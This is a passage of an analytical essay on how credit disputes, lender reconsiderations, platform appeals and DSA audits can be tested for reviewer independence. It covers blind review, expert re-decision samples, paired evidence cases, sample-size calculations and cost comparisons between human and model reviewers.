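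The bureaus' own records may be incomplete. About 90% of people who complained said they had already disputed the problem, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases, TransUnion in about 30%, and Experian in around 90% or more. Some people may have been mistaken about having filed a dispute, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences between bureaus. Only Equifax reported finding any supplier errors during the first investigation. If the other two did not record these errors, they would have had trouble learning which suppliers to distrust.

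The case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, shows how a dispute can fail despite strong evidence. Her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that she says belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the loan twice and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified it. She later sent another dispute with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued the three bureaus in January 2026.

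Cases like hers are also becoming harder for outsiders to study. The CFPB will no longer publish people's descriptions of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Researchers will still be able to count complaints but won't see what evidence people say the bureaus ignored.

### The bureaus' defence

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate. Credit-repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, and some challenge accurate ones, hoping the bureau will delete them. The CFPB now largely agrees that people are misusing its complaint system. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency announced an overhaul in June, blaming credit-repair firms and social media influencers.

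AI makes mass filing cheaper. The CFPB lists language models and AI agents among the causes of growing demands on companies and government, though it doesn't estimate how many complaints they produce. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that AI tools are also expected to lead to more lawsuits. Less is publicly known about how the bureaus use AI to sort or answer disputes.

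The volume of disputes limits how thoroughly credit bureaus can investigate each one. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021, according to ProPublica. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item. TransUnion says it has since added staff. A bureau that investigated every form letter in depth could miss its 30-day deadline for people with genuine errors.

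Relying on suppliers is also sensible in many disputes. The bank knows whether a payment arrived, while the bureau has only the bank's report. If a bureau deleted every disputed entry, lenders would lose accurate information about people who don't repay, and might charge other borrowers more to cover the risk.

These arguments justify quick checks for most disputes, but they don't justify ignoring documents that contradict the supplier. Suppose 5% of Equifax's 765,000 monthly disputes contained such documents and each took a person 15 minutes to review. That would take about 9,600 hours a month, or roughly 60 full-time employees. The true share could be much higher, but a language model could help by reading every attachment and flagging conflicts with the supplier's reply.

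Filters meant to catch mass-filed disputes can also reject genuine ones. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee found the bureaus' systems for detecting third-party involvement too broad. As more people use AI to write their letters, similar wording will become weaker evidence that a credit-repair firm sent them. A bureau could instead verify the sender's identity and then judge the documents, regardless of who or what wrote the letter.

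The CFPB's new notices tell people to dispute errors with the bureaus before complaining to the CFPB. This may reduce abuse, but it also sends people back to the process that many of them are complaining about. *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, accuses the regulator of deliberately creating barriers.

### Asking the lender to reconsider

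Correcting a credit file does not reverse a lender's earlier refusal. Ms Novak would normally have to apply again or ask the lender to reconsider.

In the US, she would usually start from an adverse-action notice, the letter a lender sends after refusing credit. It must include the main reasons or instructions for getting them. If the lender used a credit report, the notice must also name the bureau and state her rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The notice might give overdue debts as the reason without identifying the card account. She could find the account in her free report, but she would then be in the dispute process described above.

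Some lenders reconsider voluntarily. Many credit card companies let applicants phone and ask an employee to review the decision. The employee may be able to correct a mistyped income or accept an explanation for a missed payment. But the lender decides what evidence counts, and an employee who only reruns the application with the same credit file will see the $1,500 again.

Borrowers in the EU now have a stronger right under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender's assessment of whether someone can repay involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand human intervention. They can get a clear explanation of the assessment, express their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about these rights.

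The word "involves" is broader than "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender can't avoid the new right by having an employee approve the model's refusal. The applicant also doesn't have to show that the lender drew strongly on a score, as they would under the *SCHUFA* ruling. If a lender refuses credit because of a database search, the directive also requires it to tell the applicant what the search found and which database it used, so someone in Ms Novak's position would know where to send a correction.

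The directive does not require the reviewer to ignore the original score or to check the credit file against other evidence, so an employee could listen to the applicant, consult the same score and refuse again. Courts may decide that such a review is inadequate, but the right is only a few weeks old, and each member state applies it through its own legislation.

### Running a second model on declined applicants

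Lenders also recheck some refusals without being asked. Mortgage lenders have long had staff do this, partly to catch discrimination. In an automated second look, a lender runs another model on applicants its usual system declined, or passes them to a different lender. If a model also made the first decision, one AI is reviewing another's decision, as may happen with Meta's account bans.

A second model that uses the same credit file will probably share some of the first one's errors, so new data can help more. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, announced UltraFICO, which lets applicants add information from their bank accounts. Ms Novak's account could show regular income and savings, and a lender might approve her despite the supposed debt. But the wrong entry would remain in her file, and the next lender could still refuse her because of it.

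Second looks reach people who would never have appealed, which is a considerable advantage when most people don't appeal. However, the lender chooses whom to approve, and its interests only partly match the applicants'. Suppose it declines 1,000 people, 300 of whom would have repaid. It earns $500 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $2,500 on each loan a borrower doesn't.

| Second model | Would repay | Would not repay | Catch rate | Lender's profit |
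|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, approves 200 | 170 | 30 | 57% | $10,000 |
| Generous, approves 300 | 220 | 80 | 73% | −$90,000 |

The lender will choose the strict model, even though the generous one would approve 50 more people who would repay. The strict model does protect 50 other people from loans they could not repay. But this kind of second look finds the refusals that cost the lender money, and it gives applicants no chance to explain themselves.

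Lenders also can't easily measure the catch rate, because they see repayments only from people they approve. To find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid, a lender would have to lend to a sample of them or use records from other lenders that lent to them.

The interest rate on the second offer matters too. A $10,000 loan over three years costs about $1,450 in interest at 9% a year and $4,120 at 24%. If Ms Novak was refused a loan at 9% because her file listed a debt she did not owe, and a second model then offered her one at 24%, the lender could count her as a declined applicant it had helped. She would have her car, but the error would cost her almost $2,700 in extra interest.

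## Independence conditions and the audit evidence for each

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires outside auditors to check how the largest platforms handle appeals. Published audits of X and YouTube describe who decides appeals and the procedures they follow, but don't measure how many wrong decisions the reviewers catch. To show that its reviewer is independent, an organisation would need other evidence, most of which it could collect through sampling and better records.

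### What a platform audit covers

Under Article 37 of the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the law tries to protect the auditor's independence by banning conflicts of interest and limiting long relationships with one platform. Platforms must also give auditors access to data and premises. Zornetta compares these audits with bank audits, in which the auditor examines the procedures for spotting suspicious transactions rather than every transaction. However, platform auditors lack the decades of shared standards that financial auditors rely on.

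The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. Evidence may come from documents, databases, interviews or tests, including measurements and experiments. Auditors must run tests where they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and may run them elsewhere. An auditor could therefore have experts decide a sample of appeals again, but the regulation doesn't specifically call for it.

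### How auditors tested Article 20(6)

FTI Consulting's 2023–24 audit of X, published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, tested compliance with Article 20(6), which requires qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions. BDO, a new auditor, covered the following year in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers YouTube's first audit period.

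| Audit | How the auditor tested Article 20(6) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2023–24 (FTI) | Written statements, internal documents and interviews | Positive |
| X, 2024–25 (BDO) | Questions to staff and inspection of records from the complaint system | Positive |
| YouTube, 2023–24 (EY) | Questions to managers, a walkthrough, the internal policy and a sample of appeals | Positive |

None of the three auditors reports re-deciding any appeals. FTI learned that an agent at X decides each appeal and that at least one colleague corroborates the decision. BDO concluded from X's records that a qualified employee had made each decision it inspected. For its sample of YouTube appeals, EY looked at the reviewers' job titles, job descriptions and team.

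EY would have treated an error rate above 5% as a failure, with an "error" meaning an appeal handled without qualified staff. A wrongful removal upheld by a qualified employee would not count as an error. An auditor can check such a threshold with as few as 59 randomly chosen appeals. If all of them pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all appeals would fail.

The positive conclusions may well be legally correct, because Article 20(6) concerns who decides. Article 20(4), which requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and reverse unfounded decisions, is more closely related to accuracy. FTI asked X for the policies its agents applied, but X refused, citing legal privilege. FTI could not confirm that the process was diligent and non-arbitrary, yet it concluded "positive with comments". At YouTube, EY checked a sample of complaints and found that YouTube promptly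 reversed its decision whenever YouTube itself judged the decision wrong. That check would not reveal a wrongful removal that YouTube's reviewers had also failed to recognise.

The auditors describe people deciding appeals, including some appeals against automated decisions. Their reports are therefore weak evidence about platforms that have since given AI models a larger role in appeals.

According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY reached no conclusion on two parts of Article 20 in its Facebook audit because the European Commission was investigating Meta. One of them, Article 20(3), requires complaint systems to let people substantiate their complaints. The Commission later objected to Meta's system on this point.

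### Criticism of the audits and the platforms' replies

Holznagel complains more broadly that auditors rarely interpret the law themselves. They tend to copy its text as their audit criteria and add the platform's definitions. Facebook, for example, defines a timely decision on an appeal as one made within 72 hours. EY's agreement with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel also wants more ambitious testing, such as sending a platform many notices and recording what it does with them.

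*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The study covered recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, not appeals. But it lists "re-performance" as a standard audit technique, in which the auditor independently carries out a procedure to see whether it works as documented. Auditors could use this existing technique on appeals by deciding a sample of them again.

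The auditor's independence is also in doubt. FTI was unusually critical of X in the first round, and X then replaced it with BDO. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert sees a risk of "audit capture", in which auditors become too deferential to the companies they audit. On Article 20(4), X's result improved from "positive with comments" under FTI to "positive" under BDO. BDO inspected documentation of X's review process, so the better result may reflect better evidence rather than a more lenient auditor.

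Platforms have a different objection. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) points out that its five audited services complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, yet each received a negative overall opinion. It adds that a negative conclusion can result from poor documentation or an isolated event. This is a fair criticism of the overall opinion, but it doesn't answer the complaint about shallow testing, because an audit with a very strict pass mark can still test the wrong thing.

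The audits do find some faults in appeals. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 second-round reports. Negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% overall, but complaint handling was among the areas with the most negative conclusions. KPMG, which itself audits platforms, attributes the negative conclusions on users' routes to redress partly to delays and weak dispute handling. An auditor can find such faults without knowing whether the reviewer's rulings are right.

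### Seven conditions and how to test them

A reviewer that meets all seven conditions has a strong claim to be independent of the first decision. Few reviewers will meet them all perfectly, so the tests should produce measurements where possible, not just a pass or a fail.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the first decision | Compare outcomes when the reviewer can and can't see it |
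| The reviewer's errors do not track the first system's | Have experts decide a random sample again without seeing either ruling, then calculate the catch rate |
| The reviewer uses new evidence | Submit pairs of cases that differ in one decisive document |
| The reviewer has the authority and time to reverse | Examine logs of overrides and minutes per case |
| The operator gains nothing by upholding | Examine contracts, targets and budgets, and vary the money at stake in test cases |
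| An outside body can obtain the full case file | Request a random sample of files and count how many arrive complete |
| Reversals feed back into the first system | Submit similar cases later and see whether the error recurs |

### Blind decisions and overlapping errors

No reviewer can be completely blind to the first decision, because people rarely appeal against decisions in their favour. But a benefits agency that stopped Ms Hale's payments can hide its reasons, any confidence score and the model's draft from the caseworker reviewing her appeal. Software could keep these locked until the caseworker records a provisional ruling. The caseworker could then read the reasons and answer them in the letter to Ms Hale.

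To measure the effect of seeing the first decision, an agency could randomly divide 1,000 appeals into two equal groups and hide the first decision from reviewers in one group. Suppose reviewers reverse 30% of the decisions in the blind group and 20% in the other. The difference is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 15 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A model can review the same appeal with and without the first decision in separate sessions, which makes the comparison more precise.

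Blind reviewers may miss a useful fact contained in the first decision, so a higher reversal rate in the blind group doesn't show that they are better. To learn which first decisions were wrong, the agency should also have experts decide a random sample of the appeals without seeing either ruling. If every file comes from an appeal against a refusal, the experts may start to guess the first decision. Mixing in files from people whose claims succeeded would make this harder.

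The experts' answers give both the catch rate and the false-reversal rate, and comparing the two can expose shared errors. A reviewer errs on a wrong first decision by upholding it and on a correct one by reversing it. If the reviewer's errors were unrelated to the first system's, these two error rates would be about equal:

1 − catch rate ≈ false-reversal rate.

In the earlier example of three reviewers, Reviewer A missed 10% of the wrong decisions and reversed 10% of the correct ones, as this formula predicts. Reviewer B also reversed 10% of the correct decisions but missed 70% of the wrong ones. B's errors were therefore concentrated in the cases the first system got wrong.

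This comparison can't show what caused the overlap. B may have deferred to the first decision, used the same faulty record or found the same cases difficult. If the gap narrows when the agency hides the first decision, deference is probably part of the cause. If it doesn't, the agency should look for a shared model, file or reading of the rule. The test works whether a person or a model made the first decision, but the agency should report the two groups separately because the overlap may differ.

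### How many cases the agency needs

Suppose the agency expects a catch rate of about 80% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²,

where c is the expected catch rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. With c = 0.80 and d = 0.05, n is about 246.

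All 246 cases must be wrong first decisions, because the catch rate is a share of wrong first decisions. Nobody knows beforehand which decisions are wrong, so the experts have to examine many more than 246. If 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, the experts need to examine about 820 appeals. If the agency samples from all its adverse decisions and only 5% are wrong, they need to examine about 4,920 decisions.

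| Expected catch rate | Margin of error | Wrong decisions needed | Appeals, if 30% are wrong | Random decisions, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 62 | 207 | 1,240 |
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 820 | 4,920 |
| 80% | 3 points | 683 | 2,277 | 13,660 |
| 50% | 5 points | 385 | 1,283 | 7,700 |

These are averages, so a given sample may contain fewer wrong decisions. To be about 95% sure of finding at least 246, the agency should plan for roughly 900 appeals or 5,450 randomly selected decisions.

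A large agency could manage this work. If an expert spends 45 minutes on each case, 820 appeals take 615 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. The same sample would contain about 574 correct first decisions, enough to estimate a false-reversal rate of 10% to within about 2.5 points without reviewing more cases. A small lender with 200 appeals a year could combine several years of appeals or accept a wider margin of error, if it publishes the margin with the result.

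An overall rate can hide the fact that the reviewer serves one group badly. To get a figure that precise for each of ten languages, an agency would need about ten times as many cases. The European Commission's audit regulation calls for auditors to consider vulnerable groups and minorities when sampling, but it sets no minimum number for each group.

Random samples also provide little information about rare errors. If misdated wages like Ms Hale's cause 2% of an agency's wrong decisions, a sample with 246 wrong decisions will contain only about five such cases. The agency can learn more by writing 50 seeded cases with misdated wages and placing them among real appeals. It should not include these results in the overall catch rate, because that would make the error look far more common than it is.

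### People who never appeal

A sample of appeals can't show how many wrong decisions were never appealed. In the three-reviewer example, reviewer A caught 90% of the wrong decisions under appeal but corrected only 36% of all wrong decisions. An agency that published only the 90% figure would greatly overstate how well its safeguards work.

People who don't appeal may also suffer from different kinds of error than people who do. Someone who can't read the agency's letter, or who doesn't know that back pay is exempt, may never discover that the decision was wrong. If 40% of wrongly treated people appeal, the 246 wrong decisions in a random sample will include about 98 that someone appealed and 148 that nobody did. The agency could give those 148 cases to its reviewer as if the people had appealed, and see whether it catches the errors. The agency should also correct those decisions so that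 people who were owed money receive it.

The case file alone may not be enough for this test. If Ms Hale had never appealed, her payslips would not be in the file, and an expert who saw only the payroll total would agree that she had earned too much. The agency would have to ask her for documents or check the payment dates with her employer. People who ignored the agency's first letter may also ignore a request for documents, so employers' records are probably the better source where the agency has a legal right to them. Gathering this evidence costs more per case than rereading an appeal file, but without it the experts would repeat the first system's errors.

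### Testing the use of new evidence

Paired cases can show whether a reviewer reads what people send. An agency could make two versions of Ms Hale's appeal with the same payroll total of 1,800 euros. The payslips show that she earned 900 euros in April and 900 in May in the first version, and all 1,800 in May in the second. The reviewer should restore the benefit in the first version and uphold the decision in the second.

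A reviewer that ignores the payslips will uphold both decisions in a pair, and one that grants any appeal with a document attached will reverse both. Each gets half the cases right, so the agency should count a pair as a success only when both rulings are correct. If a reviewer succeeds on 85 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

The decisive document should vary in more than its content. In some pairs it could be a poor scan, a page near the end of a long file or a letter in another language. Other pairs should replace the payslips with a claimant's unsupported statement that payslips exist, because some models in the experiments on written appeals accepted such claims. Testing only with clean text would miss a reviewer that fails with photographs of payslips, and that reviewer would do badly in a benefits office.

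### Authority, time and incentives

Logs can show whether a reviewer has a realistic chance to reverse. For each appeal, they should record:

- which documents the reviewer opened, and when;
- the provisional ruling, the time at which any draft became visible, and the final ruling;
- whether a manager had to approve the ruling or later changed it;
- the version and instructions of any model involved.

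An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which drafts were wrong, so the agency should calculate how often caseworkers override drafts that the experts consider wrong. It should also compare the time caseworkers spend with the time experts need. In the study of debt cases, court staff took less than a third as long as the research assistants. Recorded time is only a rough guide, because a caseworker may leave an appeal open while answering the phone, but one who closes a 50-page appeal in 40 seconds has not read it.

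Authority matters for models too. If a model's decision to uphold takes effect at once but its decision to reverse needs a manager's consent, the process will favour the original decision, even if the model judges every case well. Auditors could detect this if the logs recorded both the model's ruling and the result the person received.

Money can influence a reviewer without anyone giving an improper order. An auditor should read the contract with the model's supplier, staff targets and the model's instructions, and find out whose budget pays for reversals. An agency could also submit test cases containing the same error, some with 60 euros at stake and others with 6,000. If the evidence is equally clear, the reviewer should catch the error equally often.

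No internal reviewer fully meets this condition, since the organisation that loses money from a reversal also employs the reviewer or runs the model. Moving the appeal to an outside body may create the opposite incentive, as critics say of the DSA's dispute bodies. Funding should reward neither result, for example through a fixed budget that doesn't depend on who wins. The same goes for auditors. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a platform can still choose a different auditor the following year.

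### Access to files and feedback

An outside body can't correct an error if it never sees the case, as usually happened with suspended accounts at Appeals Centre Europe. A rule entitling the body to the file would not have revealed this, so the body should test its access by requesting a random sample of files, setting a deadline and publishing the share that arrive complete.

When BDO audited X, it found no out-of-court disputes in the audit period, so it examined X's written procedures and concluded "positive with comments". Without a dispute to examine, BDO could not learn whether X would hand over the files. An auditor in that position could instead ask for files from ordinary appeals and have an independent reviewer try to decide those appeals.

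A complete file contains everything the first system and the reviewer used, both sets of reasons, and anything the person submitted. For an AI decision, it should also identify the model's version, its instructions and any past cases it retrieved. The outside body can then run the model again, or ask the operator to do so under supervision. If the result changes, something may be missing from the file, though some models give different answers to identical inputs. Running the model several times would help distinguish these two explanations.

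Feedback is the easiest condition to promise and probably the easiest to neglect. FTI reports that X discussed overturned cases with its agents in weekly meetings, which is sensible, but not whether the same mistakes became less common. To find out, a platform could take 100 reversals, change the identifying details and submit similar posts to the first system three months later. A benefits agency should also search for earlier cases with the same cause, a test Australia's robodebt scheme would have failed.

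Feedback can also pass the reviewer's mistakes on to the first system, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch on appeal. An agency should therefore measure the catch rate again after each major change, even if the first system has become more accurate.

### A different model, a person or a mix

Suppose the agency has the 6,750 appeals from the earlier example. A model costs 50 cents per appeal, and a person takes 45 minutes at 40 euros an hour, or 30 euros per appeal. In the mixed arrangement, a model decides every appeal, and a person separately decides 30% of them, consisting of those with important new documents and a random sample of the rest. A second person settles any disagreements, but the table leaves out this further cost.

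| | Different model | Person | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding the appeals | €3,375 | €202,500 | €64,125 |
| Decides before seeing the first decision | Easy, if the operator removes it from the file | Possible, if software locks it | Possible, if the person can't see the model's ruling either |
| Makes different errors | Uncertain, especially if both models have similar training | More likely, but not if the file is wrong | Most likely where both decide separately |
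| Uses new evidence | Can read every page, but may accept false claims | Can phone an employer, but may skip documents | The model can find conflicts for the person to check |
| Has authority and time | Time is cheap, and authority depends on the operator | Depends on workload and targets | Depends on workload for the person's share |

The remaining conditions depend mainly on the operator. Buying a different model or hiring a person won't remove a budget target or make a platform hand over its files. Models do make some record-keeping easier, because software can save every input automatically, whereas a caseworker's reasons may exist only in a short note.

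Testing the model by having experts decide 820 appeals again costs 24,600 euros, if they also take 45 minutes per appeal at 40 euros an hour. That is about seven times the cost of the model's own work, so an agency that bought the model to save money may be tempted to skip the test. Even with four tests a year, the total would be about 102,000 euros, roughly half the cost of having people decide everything. Human reviewers need testing too, although they don't all change at once, as a model can when its supplier releases a new version.

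The mixed arrangement can provide some of the human review needed to test it. A random sample of 820 is about 12% of the agency's appeals, well within the 30% that people decide anyway. If those people are skilled and see neither earlier ruling, their decisions can serve as the experts' answers. The agency must keep this random sample separate from the appeals it selected for their new documents, because those probably contain more errors than the rest.

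For disputes about records and arithmetic, a well-tested model with a random human check looks like the best value. A person should decide more of the cases that depend on credibility or discretion, where the right answer is harder to establish and a model's success at catching payslip errors says little about how well it would judge. Using a different model without testing it is the hardest choice to defend, because nobody would know whether it is independent of the first system.

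### Objections to the tests

Experts disagree about the right answer in some cases, and even a few expert mistakes can distort the results. Suppose a reviewer has a true catch rate of 80% and a false-reversal rate of 10%, and the experts misjudge 5% of cases at random. In a sample of 820 appeals, they will label about 262 first decisions wrong, including 29 that were correct. The reviewer's apparent catch rate falls to 72%.

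The distortion is much greater in a random sample of all decisions. If only 5% of the first decisions are wrong and the expert error rate is 5%, half of the decisions labelled wrong are actually correct, and the apparent catch rate falls to 45%. The agency can correct much of this by having a second expert review every decision labelled wrong and counting only those that both experts label wrong. If the second expert's mistakes are independent of the first's, the apparent catch rate rises to 76.5%. The second expert has to read about 470 of the 4,920 cases.

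A second opinion doesn't help if all the experts share a mistaken reading of the law, as Dutch officials and judges did in the childcare benefits affair. The panel should therefore include people from outside the agency, such as lawyers who represent claimants. Some disagreements will remain because the rule allows more than one reasonable answer. The agency should report those cases separately and publish their number so that it can't hide its failures among them.

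Reviewers may also recognise seeded cases. A caseworker might notice an employer that doesn't exist and take unusual care with the file, which would inflate the catch rate. A model could also react to artificial details, or find the original ruling in a database of past appeals. To reduce this risk, the agency can base its seeded cases on real ones, send them through the normal queue and replace them regularly. Afterwards, it can ask caseworkers to pick out the seeded cases from a mixed set. If they do no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have affected the results. Having experts decide real appeals again avoids the problem, as long as the reviewer doesn't know which appeals the agency will choose.

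Privacy is a stronger objection. An account file can contain private messages, images of abuse and information about people who never agreed to share it. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson says Appeals Centre Europe lacks the "privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share the user data the centre needs. The user who brings a dispute can consent to sharing their own data, but can't consent for everyone else in the file.

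These concerns justify controlled access rather than no access. An outside reviewer could read files on the platform's premises or in a secure system that records every page opened. The platform could remove other people's names where they don't affect the case. The DSA already requires platforms to give their outside auditors access to relevant data under confidentiality safeguards.

Privacy also doesn't justify withholding the basic facts about a test. The public version of BDO's audit redacts the description of the complaint records BDO inspected, so readers can't tell how many there were. Publishing the sample size, the selection method and the number of errors would not identify any user.
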